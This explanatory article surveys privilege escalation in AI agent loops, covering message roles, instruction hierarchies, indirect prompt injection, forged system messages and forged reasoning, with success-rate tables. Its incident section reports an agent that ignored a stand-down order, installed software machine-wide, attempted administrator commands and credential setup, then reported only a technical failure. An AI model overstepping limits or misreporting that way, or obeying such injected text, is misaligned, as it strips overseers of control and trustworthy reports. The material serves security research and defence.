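# Privilege escalation across turns in AI agent loops

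## How an agent loop works and what privilege means in it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, fetching web pages and sending messages. This software, called the agent harness, builds the model's input, runs its tools and enforces its permissions. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which work on a programmer's own files, are two widely used agents.

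An agent reads text from its developers and its user, but much of what it reads comes from files, websites and program output whose authors the user may never have heard of. Unlike the user, a web page's author has no right to give the agent orders. In ordinary computing, privilege escalation means gaining rights that nobody granted. In an agent, a piece of text can gain such rights by arriving with little privilege and having more some steps later. Whether this can happen depends on how the agent carries text from one step to the next and on which kind of privilege is meant.

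### Running a project's tests

Suppose a programmer opens Codex in a project folder and asks it to run the test suite. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this request to illustrate the kinds of message in a coding agent's conversation. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), explains how Codex handles a request internally.

The context is everything the model receives at one step. It is a list of messages, each with a message role, which is a label such as system, user, assistant or tool. OpenAI adds a developer role between system and user.

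According to Bolin, the context opens with a system message from OpenAI's server, the definitions of the available tools and a set of base instructions. The harness then adds a developer message about the sandbox, which limits the files a command can write and controls whether it can use the network. A user message may follow with standing instructions that the harness has gathered from several sources, and another user message gives the working directory and the type of command shell. The programmer's request comes after all of these. The table follows the task to its end, assuming that one test fails and the model opens the file concerned.

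| Stage | What enters the context | Role | Where the text came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vendor's instructions, sandbox description | System, developer | OpenAI and the harness |
| Start | Standing instructions, working directory | User | Stored text and the harness |
| Request | The request to run the tests | User | The programmer |
| Round 1 | A call to the test command | Assistant | The model |
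| Round 1 | The test report, with one failure | Tool | The test program and the project's code |
| Round 2 | A call to open the failing test file | Assistant | The model |
| Round 2 | The contents of the file | Tool | Whoever wrote the file |
| Round 3 | A closing message on what went wrong | Assistant | The model |

The last two columns do not fully match, because the programmer typed only one of the messages that carry the user role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, uses the user role for input from end users and also as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". A role is therefore the application's choice about how to present a piece of text, and the model does not generate it. A text's provenance is where it actually came from, whatever its role.

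Vendors also package the same material differently. He and colleagues compare four request formats. OpenAI's older format has a dedicated tool message, while its newer one returns tool output as a separate type of item. Anthropic's format puts tool output inside a user message, in a structured block marked as a tool result. He and colleagues still count this block as tool-level text, because the block, not the outer message, indicates how the model should treat it. In every format, the messages become a single sequence with special markers separating the types, so the model receives the labels and the labelled text through the same channel.

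### Why each round feeds the next

The loop has a compact description. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, write the basic model as two equations:

$$T_i = M(C_i; \mathcal{T})$$

$$C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \mathrm{exec}(T_i; \mathcal{E})$$

Here $C_i$ is the context at round $i$, $M$ is the model, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of available tools and $T_i$ is the set of tool calls the model outputs. The harness may check permissions or request the user's approval before it executes those calls against the environment $\mathcal{E}$, which includes the files, the machine and whatever the agent can reach over a network. The results join the old context to form $C_{i+1}$.

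In the example, $C_1$ holds the request, $T_1$ is the test command and its result is the failure report. Substituting one equation into the other gives the model's next choice:

$$T_2 = M(C_1 \cup \mathrm{exec}(T_1; \mathcal{E}); \mathcal{T})$$

The model's input includes what the agent reads from its environment. Anyone who can write to a part of the environment that the agent reads can therefore influence what the agent does next and in later rounds.

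The union sign is a simplification, because a real context is an ordered list. Bolin explains that the Codex harness appends new items to the end, so each new prompt begins with the whole of the old one. OpenAI chose this for speed, because the servers can reuse earlier computation when the beginning of a prompt has not changed. Codex also sends the full list with every request and does not rely on the server to remember the conversation, so the text in the list is the model's working record of the task. A sentence added in round 2 is still there in round 40 unless the harness has shortened the conversation, which Codex does once the length passes a threshold.

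Bolin uses "turn" for a longer unit, everything from a user's message to the agent's final reply. One turn may contain hundreds of tool calls. When the user sends a second message, the harness builds the next turn's prompt from the previous turn's messages and tool calls, plus the new message. What is true between rounds is therefore also true between turns.

Tool results are meant to affect the agent's next step, and would be useless if they couldn't. When a test failure report names a file, for example, the model opens that file without being told to. Designers therefore can't remove the influence of outside text, so they try to limit what kind of influence it has. A test report may inform the model's choice of next step, but it should not be able to give the agent a new task.

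### Message roles and the instruction hierarchy

Some ranking of sources is hard to avoid. If the harness passed everything to the model as undifferentiated text, He and colleagues argue, the model could not distinguish a user's instruction from an attacker's insertion. Vendors usually address this by training their models to follow the instruction hierarchy, the rule that instructions in higher roles prevail over those in lower ones. A text's instruction privilege is how much it may direct the model, given its role.

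OpenAI's Model Spec of 27 October 2025 (a further edition followed that December) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest. They come only from the document itself, and no message can override them. System messages, which only OpenAI can supply, come next, followed by developer messages and then user messages. Guidelines rank below these, and context alone can override them. Assistant messages, tool messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside any other message rank last and have no authority.

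To decide what to follow, the model should first collect the candidate instructions from the specification and from unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages. It should then discard any that conflict with the letter or implied intent of a higher-level instruction, are superseded by a later message at the same level, or look like a mistake. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* illustrates this ranking with two requests. A request for help with a bomb crosses a hard boundary. But the model should generally grant a user's request to be insulted for fun, because that request has more authority than the policy against abuse.

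Under this procedure, when messages of equal rank conflict, the later one prevails, so a message's position in the list matters as well as its role. Messages in the lowest class can also gain authority by delegation. OpenAI wants the model to ignore instructions in tool output "unless an applicable higher-level instruction delegates authority to it". Sometimes the user wants such delegation. If the programmer asks the agent to follow the project's contributor guide, the guide's instructions count even though they arrive in a tool message.

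Accounts differ on where the model's own earlier messages rank in the order of priority. Bolin lists assistant as the lowest of four roles and leaves tool output off the list. Li and colleagues describe OpenAI's roles as five ranks, with assistant above tool. OpenAI's specification puts both assistant and tool messages in the class without authority. This matters because a model often restates what a tool returned, and the restatement carries the assistant role. Restating tool output therefore moves it up a rank in Li and colleagues' description but not in OpenAI's specification.

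Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) uses the term "principals" for the people and organisations whose instructions carry weight. There are three types: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the users of those products. A party's position in the conversation decides whether it counts as an operator or a user, so a lone developer can be both. Claude should trust principals roughly in the order listed, but Anthropic adds that "This is not a strict hierarchy". Users have some entitlements that operators cannot remove, an operator who asks for clearly harmful behaviour loses trust, and Claude should not defer to Anthropic in everything. An operator may give a user more trust, but never more than the operator has.

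Anthropic classes tool results, documents and search results as conversational inputs, not principals, and wants Claude to treat any instructions in them as information. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them, but should consider the fact that the email contains them when deciding how to act on the user's wishes. This leaves more to the model's judgement than a fixed ranking would. Anthropic accepts, for instance, that Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool but be sceptical of an unreliable website.

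The companies agree on the main point, that the model should not treat a tool result as a command. Both are describing intended behaviour, however. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the specification, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. Training makes a model tend to follow the hierarchy, with exceptions, whereas an operating system checks a file permission on every access.

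### Three things called privilege

Instruction privilege concerns only what may direct the model. Discussions of agents also use "privilege" for two other things, and any one of the three can change without the others changing.

Execution permission is the set of actions the harness lets the agent take without new approval from the user. In Codex, it depends on the sandbox, the list of writable folders and the rules for when to ask for approval. It can also vary between tools within one session. The sandbox Bolin describes covers only Codex's built-in shell tool, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

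Agent identity is the account and credentials under which an agent acts in other systems. When the agent uploads code to a hosting service, the service receives an account name and a token, but not the conversation that led to the upload.

The test-running agent illustrates all three. Suppose it reads the contributor guide as an ordinary file, and the programmer then tells it to follow the guide's instructions for failing tests. This raises the instruction privilege of the guide's text but leaves the sandbox and the account unchanged.

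Suppose instead that the programmer turns on network access halfway through the session. This expands the agent's execution permission but changes neither its account nor the role of any text in the context. Codex reports such a change to the model by appending a new developer message with the revised description of the sandbox. The sandbox's limits are enforced separately from this description, so text elsewhere in the context that describes wider limits does not by itself create them. Stored approvals, known as allow rules, can also expand execution permission.

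As an example of a change in agent identity, suppose the programmer replaces a read-only token for the hosting service with an administrator's token. The harness already let the agent run the upload command, and no message has changed role. The service used to reject the upload but now accepts it.

An action on an outside system happens only if the model proposes it, the harness allows it and that system accepts the credentials. Text with the full authority of a user request can therefore do little if the agent has no network access and no credentials. But an agent with an administrator's token is dangerous even if outside text always stays in the tool role, because the model may follow that text anyway.

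### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

In indirect prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in material that the agent reads while working. Perez and Ribeiro showed in 2022 that a person typing into a model's prompt could divert it from its task. Greshake and colleagues extended the problem in 2023 to people who never touch the prompt. According to He and colleagues' summary of that work, attackers could use poisoned external data to remotely control applications built on language models, including their calls to other software. Li and colleagues list where agents now encounter such text, including web pages, search results, downloaded documents, and the issues and proposed changes on code-hosting sites.

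In the test example, an attack could enter through the failure report. Part of the report may come from a package that a stranger maintains, and that part could contain an instruction meant for the agent instead of the programmer. That instruction has the tool role, so it has no authority under either company's rule. If the model obeys it anyway, the hierarchy has failed, but the text is still labeled as tool output and no permission has changed.

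The attacker in such a case needs no access rights. He et al. assume an attacker who has no shell access, controls neither the user's request nor the sandbox policy, and can act only through what the agent proposes and the surrounding system authorises. In computer security, an agent in this position is called a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate rights that is led to use them for someone who lacks them.

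Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988, in *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users specify a file for debugging output, and one user specified the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write in that directory. The user had no permission to modify them, but nothing in the request showed whose permission the compiler was using.

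Hardy's remedy was to pass rights along with requests. In the design he favoured, a user would give the compiler a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user without a right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give. Text in an agent's context comes with a message role, but the role does not record what the text's author was entitled to ask for.

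## What counts as privilege escalation in an agent

An operating system records what each account is allowed to do, so privilege escalation is fairly easy to define. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual forms. On Linux, a user with few rights can gain access to another user's files (horizontal escalation) or take control of the whole machine (vertical escalation). On Android, an app without permission to read the phone's location can obtain it through the settings app, which then acts as a confused deputy. Two apps can also pool their permissions to do something neither could do alone.

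An agent has no such record for a request. The harness limits which commands the agent can run, but nobody has written down which of those commands a request like "run the test suite" authorizes. Researchers have therefore defined escalation against different baselines, so the same event can count as escalation under one definition but not under another.

### Four definitions

Ji and colleagues start from the task. For a user's request $q$, they assume a set $T_q$, the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil it. An agent $a$ escalates when it takes an action $\tau_a$ outside that set:

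$$\tau_a \notin T_q$$

Actions include tool calls and messages to other agents, along with their arguments. If a task requires emailing a colleague, sending the same email to a stranger falls outside $T_q$.

This formula tests what the task needs, which can differ from what the agent is entitled to do. An agent that opens a file and finds it irrelevant has gone outside $T_q$, although few users would object. Conversely, if the tests can't run without a missing system package, installing it belongs to $T_q$ even if the machine's owner forbids installations. The formula also takes the request as given. When a guest in a smart home asks an agent to open the front door, opening it is exactly what the request needs, but Ji and colleagues treat such a guest as an attacker. Their threat model therefore relies on an idea of entitlement that the formula lacks.

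The SEAgent paper acknowledges another difficulty, that $T_q$ comes from an imagined oracle and is often unknown in advance. The paper's defence, SEAgent, instead checks the flow of information between tools and agents against fixed rules.

He and colleagues start from the text. They order instruction levels as tool, user and "system-effective", the last of which covers system prompts and any other text that can constrain an ordinary user task. A piece of content $c$ has an origin level $P(c)$, the level at which it first enters the agent, and this never changes. Each time the harness builds a context, it assigns the content a level again, written $P_{\mathrm{har}}(c)$. Escalation occurs when

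$$P_{\mathrm{har}}(c) > P(c)$$

The privilege level of text rises during context reconstruction, when the harness builds a new context from existing text. Suppose an agent copies a line from a web page into a task for a subagent, a second agent that it starts to handle part of the work. The subagent may receive that line as a user message, with nothing to show that it came from a web page.

The origin level $P(c)$ is the level at which the harness first loads a text, regardless of who wrote it. If the harness loads an outsider's text at user level from the start, $P(c)$ is already "user" and there is no rise to detect, however little authority the outsider has. Li and colleagues define a similar rise in role, but the later text only has to resemble the earlier text, so their definition also covers paraphrases. They add a separate class for text that moves to a place where it persists longer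 or is loaded more widely, even if its role stays the same.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, starts from a series of calls. "Semantic privilege escalation" occurs when an agent makes calls $a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_n$, each of them authorised, but the compound effect

$$\mathrm{effect}(a_1 \circ a_2 \circ \cdots \circ a_n)$$

exceeds what the authorisation was meant to cover. An agent may have permission to read a configuration file and permission to post to a website, for example, without having permission to publish the file. Chu also describes "capability creep", in which an agent gathers more access over successive calls than any single task requires.

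*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) labels the text of attacks using seven components, one of which is privilege escalation. McHugh divides this component in two because the literature uses the phrase for two things. "Alignment bypass" overcomes a model's refusals, for instance by persuading it to play a character who has no rules. "Capability abuse" leads an agent to use permissions it already holds, so there may be no refusal to overcome. An attack can involve either, both or neither. McHugh's main example of capability abuse is EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a malicious email led the assistant to send out data it could already read.

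This is an escalation even though Copilot's permissions stayed the same, because the attacker who sent the email could reach data through Copilot that they had no access to themselves. The compiler in Hardy's account likewise had the same rights before and after it overwrote the billing file. A defender who watches only for changes in an agent's permissions will miss attacks of this kind.

### Four test cases

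The four cases below show how the definitions differ. In the first, a test report contains an instruction to upload the project's source code, and the agent obeys, using network access it already has. In the second, a file contains text made to look like a system message, and the model ignores it. In the third, the main agent passes a package's documentation to a subagent in a user message, but the subagent never acts on it. In the fourth, an agent oversteps with no attacker involved.

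| Case | Ji and colleagues | He and colleagues | Chu | McHugh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected command within the agent's permissions | Yes | No | No | Capability abuse |
| Forged system message, ignored | No | No | No | Not for the forgery alone |
| Relabelled text, never acted on | Only if the task did not need the message | Yes | No | Depends on what the text asks for |
| Overstepping with no attacker | Yes, but outside their study | Only if text rises in level | Only if each call was authorised | No attack text to label |

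In the first case, the injected text has the tool role when it arrives and still has it when the model obeys, so for He and colleagues this is a prompt injection without an escalation. The case doesn't meet Chu's definition either, because it involves only one call, and the same effect would have to be both authorised and beyond what was authorised. Reading "authorised" as "allowed by the harness" and "beyond what was authorised" as "beyond what the user intended" could avoid the contradiction, but Chu describes the escalation as a product of combining actions.

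Ji and colleagues' definition detects unnecessary actions, so it can miss outside control that produces only necessary ones. Suppose the injected text in this case instead told the agent to rerun the tests, which the task already required. An outsider would have directed the agent, but every action would still be inside $T_q$.

McHugh puts the forged system message under a separate component, "context-break", because it is meant to change where instructions seem to begin. It counts as privilege escalation only if it is also meant to overcome a refusal or steer a tool. McHugh assigns these labels according to what the attacker is trying to do, so they apply even to failed attempts. One of McHugh's examples is a 2025 malware sample containing text meant to make an AI analyst report the file as harmless. The text failed against the models that Check Point Research tested, but McHugh still records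 a weak attempt at alignment bypass.

If the model had obeyed the forged message, the error would have been role confusion, or treating text as if it came from a role other than its real one. This still would not be escalation as He and colleagues use the term, because the harness had labelled the text correctly throughout.

He and colleagues count the third case as an escalation because their definition requires neither execution nor a security effect. In their tests such text often led to harmful actions, but the definition applies before anyone knows whether it will. This helps a harness developer because the label is wrong as soon as the text rises, and any later step may rely on it. However, harmless text can also satisfy the inequality, as when an agent quotes a test failure while delegating a repair, so a count of such rises can include cases that are not attacks.

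Ji and colleagues count a message from one agent to another as an action. In their view, the main agent escalates privilege if it sends a subagent a message that the task did not need, whatever the subagent does afterwards. They do not count it as escalation if the harness moves the text without any action by an agent.

### An escalation with no attacker

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a real incident of the fourth kind. It took place at a University of Cincinnati laboratory that used six agents in its daily work. The main agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and could run shell commands without any software checking them. A second agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work. The main agent had guidelines to ask first about anything uncertain, but also to be resourceful before asking. The guidelines included no policy on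 installing software.

Six hours before the incident, the laboratory's principal investigator asked both agents about a new command-line tool. The main agent recommended installing it immediately. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had examined the tool's security or shown a need for it, and the investigator agreed to wait. The reviewing agent then sent the main agent a message telling it not to proceed. The main agent acknowledged the message, but no software enforced the decision.

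The investigator later forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion, without asking for an installation. The thread was written for human developers. When asked for the day's insights, the main agent pointed to real configuration problems and presented the tool as the solution. The investigator replied "continué", which in their usual mix of Spanish and English meant "keep talking". The agent said it would install the tool with the investigator's approval, and it ran the first command in the same turn.

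| Minutes after the thread arrived | What the agent tried | Reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | To install the tool's add-ons | Project | Stopped at a confirmation prompt |
| 4 | To install them without waiting for confirmation | Project | Added 107 add-ons and overwrote the register of existing ones |
| 6 | To set up a login for the tool | Credentials | Failed because the program was missing |
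| 7 | To install the program for the whole machine | Whole machine | Succeeded |
| 9 | To set up the login again | Credentials | Failed because it needed further cloud software |
| 10 | To install that software as an administrator | Administrator | Failed because the agent lacked the rights |

Twelve minutes in, the investigator asked what the agent was installing and told it to stop. The agent stopped and said it had mistaken "continué" for permission.

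Cuadros and Maiga write that each step's failure triggered the next step. Their log differs slightly, since both attempts to set up a login followed successful installations. But the moves to a machine-wide installation and then to an administrator command each followed a failure. The agent treated these failures as technical obstacles and did not ask again whether it had permission to continue.

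About eighteen hours after the thread arrived, the main agent told the reviewing agent that the installation had failed because a dependency was missing, but didn't mention that nobody had authorised the installation. The reviewing agent found and removed the machine-wide program, but a fuller examination three days after the incident showed that the 107 add-ons were still on disk and the laboratory's 17 original add-ons were missing from the register.

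The agent's formal rights had changed very little. It could have run the machine-wide installation before it saw the thread, and the one limit the machine enforced, on administrator commands, held. The login attempts would have mattered more if they had succeeded. The agent had no access to email, calendars or cloud services, and a working login could have given it such access. That would have changed its agent identity as well as the software on the machine.

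Ji and colleagues' definition covers the incident, because neither a request for insights nor an invitation to keep talking requires an installation. But this result depends heavily on how one reads "continué", which Cuadros and Maiga accept was ambiguous in context. If it approved the installation, $T_q$ could also include the later commands, because the tool would not work without them. A test based on need would then let one vague word justify an administrator command. Cuadros and Maiga recommend separate authorisation at each privilege boundary, which would block that inference.

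The other definitions fit this case less well. The thread arrived as an ordinary conversational message, and nothing in the account suggests that the harness later raised its level, so the inequality from He and colleagues does not hold. Chu's definition requires each call to be authorised, but the order to stand down had already prohibited the first one. Capability creep is closer, although Chu presents it as a class of attack. McHugh's scheme labels an attacker's aims, and this case has no attacker.

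The incident does not show that the thread caused the agent's behaviour. Cuadros and Maiga propose that the thread made the general instruction to be resourceful outweigh the specific order to stand down. They use "ambient persuasion" as a provisional name for ordinary content that precedes unauthorised action in this way. But the agent had already wanted the tool six hours earlier. Cuadros and Maiga also consider two simpler explanations, unsafe engineering and models' general difficulty with conflicting instructions, and cannot rule out either. In a later debrief the agent blamed the persuasive article, but its first report had described only a technical failure, so they rely on the logs. Cuadros built and operated the system and took part in the incident, which is another reason to give the logs more weight than their interpretation.

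### The assumption of an attacker

Ji and colleagues state that an agent escalates if it independently takes an action outside $T_q$. To limit their study, they assume that agents do this only when adversarial input prompts them. The Cincinnati incident is a counterexample to that assumption, though one case doesn't show how common such events are.

Other research suggests that it was not an isolated event. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark of harmless requests that an agent can complete without exceeding its authorisation. In one example, three of the four coding agents destroyed an old configuration file. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents went beyond what the user authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In 1.5% of runs, they exceeded their authorisation without completing the task. On matched pairs of tasks, the rates were similar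 whether or not the unauthorised action directly harmed safety or privacy.

These rates measure authorisation, so they aren't rates of escalation under Ji and colleagues' definition, which would also count actions that are permitted but unnecessary. They still matter for defences that look for an attacker's influence. SEAgent's basic rules, for example, respond mainly when information from an untrusted source leads to a sensitive action, and the system allows anything that matches no rule. If an agent exceeds its authorisation because of a trusted user's message, there may be no untrusted source for such defences to detect.

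### Escalation, prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is a way of getting instructions to a model, while jailbreaking means overcoming its refusals. Either can happen without the other. A user can jailbreak a chatbot that has no tools and reads no outside text. The agent in the first test case followed an injection when it uploaded source code, but this wasn't a jailbreak if the model would have uploaded the code for any user who asked.

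Sources classify jailbreaking differently. McHugh notes that the security foundation OWASP treats it as a form of prompt injection, while the programmer Simon Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection", treats the two as separate. McHugh's scheme counts a jailbreak as a kind of privilege escalation, because its alignment bypass category is essentially jailbreaking. For Ji and colleagues, a jailbroken agent has escalated only once it takes an action outside $T_q$. For He and colleagues, a jailbreak is not escalation unless some text also rises in level.

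He and colleagues distinguish their attack from prompt injection because injected text stays at its original privilege level, while the text in their attack moves to a higher one. They also say the attack does not rely on prompt injection, but it does need an "inducing instruction", which is tool-level text that leads the main agent to pass something on. An outsider has placed that instruction in material the agent reads, so it still counts as indirect prompt injection in the broad sense. Relabelling then adds a second stage, in which a model can obey the attacker while correctly following the instruction hierarchy.

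The most useful definition depends on what someone wants to find out. A harness developer can test He and colleagues' inequality by comparing the level at which text arrived with its level in later contexts, without judging what the user wanted. That comparison would have found nothing wrong in Cincinnati. To tell whether an agent overstepped, a user has to compare its actions with what the user authorised. Ji and colleagues' definition comes closest to this, provided the permitted set reflects the user's limits as well as the task's needs. Chu's definition is most relevant to people who write permission rules, because a rule applied to one call at a time can allow every step towards a result nobody wanted. McHugh's labels help analysts compare attacks that use different wording, including failed ones.

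## Text that imitates a system message

A fake system message on a web page reaches the model in the tool role and keeps that role. The attacker hopes for role confusion, in which the model gives the text the authority of a system message anyway.

Imitating a system message can work because the model receives role labels in the same sequence as the text they label. A formatting rule called a chat template adds markers showing where each message begins and which role it has. Software called a tokenizer then converts the result into numbered tokens, each standing for a word, part of a word or a marker. The model must infer who is speaking from these tokens alone, and some of them come from text written by outsiders.

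### Control tokens, role labels and markup tags

Chat templates usually mark roles with reserved control tokens, vocabulary entries that ordinary writing should never produce. But each control token also has a spelled-out form, and a tokenizer may convert that form into the reserved token wherever it appears, including in outside text. The model then receives the same token that a real message boundary would produce. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) tested 256 chat tokenizers from the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. All of them converted control strings in a user's message into reserved tokens, and 99.6% also did so through the function that serving software uses to apply the template.

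A plain-text role label, such as a speaker's name followed by a colon, consists of ordinary tokens. Such labels once marked who was speaking, as control tokens do now. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) recounts that before models had formal roles, people wrote speakers' names into prompts so that the model would answer a question instead of continuing the text.

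Harnesses also use their own markup tags, for instance to set off a note about the working directory inside a user message. These tags can look like control tokens to a human reader, but they are ordinary text that an outsider can also write. Some applications turn even the real roles into ordinary text. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) examines software that renders a template with several roles into a single string and sends it as one user message. The application's real system instruction then has the same user role as an imitation of one.

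Each kind of imitation needs a different defence. A tokenizer can avoid producing control tokens from outside text, because the list of those tokens is fixed. A harness can escape its own tags in outside text by replacing the characters that mark them as tags, but this works only for tags whose characters the escaping function changes. The defence against plain role labels depends largely on the model's judgement, because filtering them out would damage ordinary transcripts and chat logs.

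PIAtlas, which classifies prompt injections by how their text is built, puts imitations of system messages in a class called "Structural Spoofing". Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, define this class as changing the apparent source of an instruction. Its five techniques are delimiters, control tokens, instructions disguised as structured data, fabricated dialogue and counterfeit tool results. The class covers only authority claimed through format. If an outsider claims in a normal sentence to be an administrator, PIAtlas classifies that as "Social Engineering", though one attack can use both.

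Damianakis and Psounis found structural spoofing in 35% of 4,663 attack templates, nearly all from public benchmarks. They found it in 76% of a sample of 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences. These percentages show what attackers tried, which may differ from what worked. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and another competition achieved their objective.

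### Whether style or label decides the role a model perceives

Ye and colleagues propose that prompt injection works through role confusion. Their argument has five premises:

1. A model receives all its text as one sequence, in which tags are the official sign of each role.
2. Each role has its own privilege. The model should treat tool output as information, for example, but act on the conclusions of its own reasoning.
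3. The model also recognises roles by other cues, such as style, and outsiders can control these cues.
4. When the cues and the tag disagree, the cues prevail.
5. Text that the model takes to be in a role receives that role's privilege.

If all five are true, a command on a web page succeeds because the model misidentifies it as a user's command. Alternatively, the model may correctly identify the text as coming from a tool and follow it anyway. Earlier studies found that moving an instruction from one role to another often left a model's output unchanged, but output alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

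Ye and colleagues therefore built "role probes" to measure what happens inside the model. They took web text that contained no instructions and wrapped the same passages in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only what effect the tags had. For a token $t$ with internal state $h_t$, "CoTness" is the estimated probability that the model represents the token as its own reasoning, or chain of thought:

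$$\mathrm{CoTness}(t) = P(\mathrm{CoT} \mid h_t)$$

"Userness", "Toolness" and "Systemness" are the corresponding probabilities for other roles.

They first tried the probes on a gardening conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's text averaged 3%. After they removed every tag, the reasoning still averaged 83%. When they then wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

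In a wider test with four open models and 200 real conversations, Ye and colleagues put users' text inside tool tags, where a command hidden in a web page would appear. The text's average Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and its Toolness never rose above 20%. These results support the premise that style outweighs the tag. But the paper's statement that "the boundary does not exist in latent space" goes a little too far, because Toolness was higher with tool tags than with user tags, which suggests that the tag has some effect.

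Ye and colleagues tested whether the perceived role changes behaviour by using forged reasoning, outside text that resembles the model's own reasoning and argues for compliance. Across six OpenAI models and 313 harmful requests, forged reasoning succeeded in 61% of attempts on average. When another model rewrote the text to keep the argument but remove the style of the target model's reasoning, the success rate fell to 10%. Absurd justifications succeeded about as often as plausible ones (60% and 63%).

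They also tested agents that had to summarise a web page containing a planted command to upload a file of secrets. On its own, the command worked in 0–2% of attempts, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it worked in 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to 56–70% on every model.

The probe scores also predicted which attacks would succeed. Across 626 attempts with original or rewritten reasoning, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest. In 1,000 attempts on an agent, the command stayed the same while the surrounding text varied, and the success rate rose from 2% to 70% as Userness increased.

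Some of the templates surrounding the command stated in ordinary words that it came from the user. These made up 24% of all templates but all of the top 5% by Userness. PIAtlas would classify such a statement as social engineering, because it claims authority in prose. Damianakis and Psounis say they would merge two classes if models were found to process both parts of an attack in a single decision. The probe results are some evidence that models process format and plain claims about the speaker this way.

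The hypothesis is less able to explain why models rejected nearly all the planted commands that came without forged reasoning. If models perceive user-style text in a tool result as user text, more of those commands should have worked. Ye and colleagues say the models had memorised common attack patterns. That may be right, but then perceived role alone doesn't determine behaviour.

The rival explanation also has some support. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 turns in which the model Qwen3-8B had read an injection and a probe had detected the exposure. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still took an action that didn't defend against it, a failure that better recognition of roles wouldn't necessarily fix.

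The evidence on system messages is mixed. Ye and colleagues found that Systemness fell steadily with distance from the start of the context, and that inserting system tags later had no effect. A false system message in a web page arrives late, so by this measure the model should not mistake it for a real one. But Gupta and Tembey found an association between Systemness and injection success in two other open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They compared 2,000 injections per model with 1,000 harmless prompts, using AUROC, the probability that a measure scores a random injection above a random harmless prompt (0.5 is chance).

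| Measure | Model | Successful injections | Failed injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemness | Qwen | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Systemness | Gemma | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention moving away from the user's task | Qwen | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Attention moving away from the user's task | Gemma | 0.89 | 0.64 |

Successful injections looked more like system text than failed ones, although the difference was small on Gemma. The attention-based measure identified successful attacks better on both models. Gupta and Tembey, who work for the security vendor Operant AI, call their version of the role probe exploratory. They also tested many kinds of injection, so their results do not isolate the effect of imitating a system message.

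### How much difference a label makes

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured how imitated role markers affect the success rate of an injection. They placed malicious instructions in tool results, either as plain text or in the model's own chat template, with imitated system and user markers. They tested nine models on two benchmarks for tool-using agents, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out every step of the injected task. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for the six models with public templates.

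| Model | InjecAgent, plain text | InjecAgent, imitated template | AgentDojo, plain text | AgentDojo, imitated template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 8.5 | 39.4 | 17.5 | 54.8 |
| GPT-oss | 0.0 | 14.2 | 0.3 | 51.4 |
| Llama-4 | 50.1 | 79.4 | 1.0 | 17.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 57.3 | 0.3 | 20.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 5.9 | 29.3 |
| Grok-2 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 6.1 | 19.3 |
| Average | 15.1 | 45.9 | 5.2 | 32.1 |

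The imitated template made attacks more successful on every model and both benchmarks, and a variant that forged several turns of conversation often did better. The smallest gain was for Grok-2 on InjecAgent. Grok-2's template separates roles only lightly, and Chang and colleagues suggest that clearer markers give an imitation more authority.

Some of these attacks may have succeeded for reasons other than the role confusion Ye and colleagues describe. *Nameless Tokenization* found that tokenizers usually convert imitated markers into reserved tokens. If that happened here, the model received real control tokens in the wrong place, and the fault lay in how the software prepared the input rather than in how the model interpreted style.

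Templates borrowed from other models are a cleaner test of imitation, because their markers are more likely to reach the target model as ordinary text. Chang and colleagues found that borrowed templates could also work, and that they succeeded more often when they more closely resembled the target's own template. Imitated templates also worked on closed models whose real templates are not public, so exact control tokens can't explain every successful attack.

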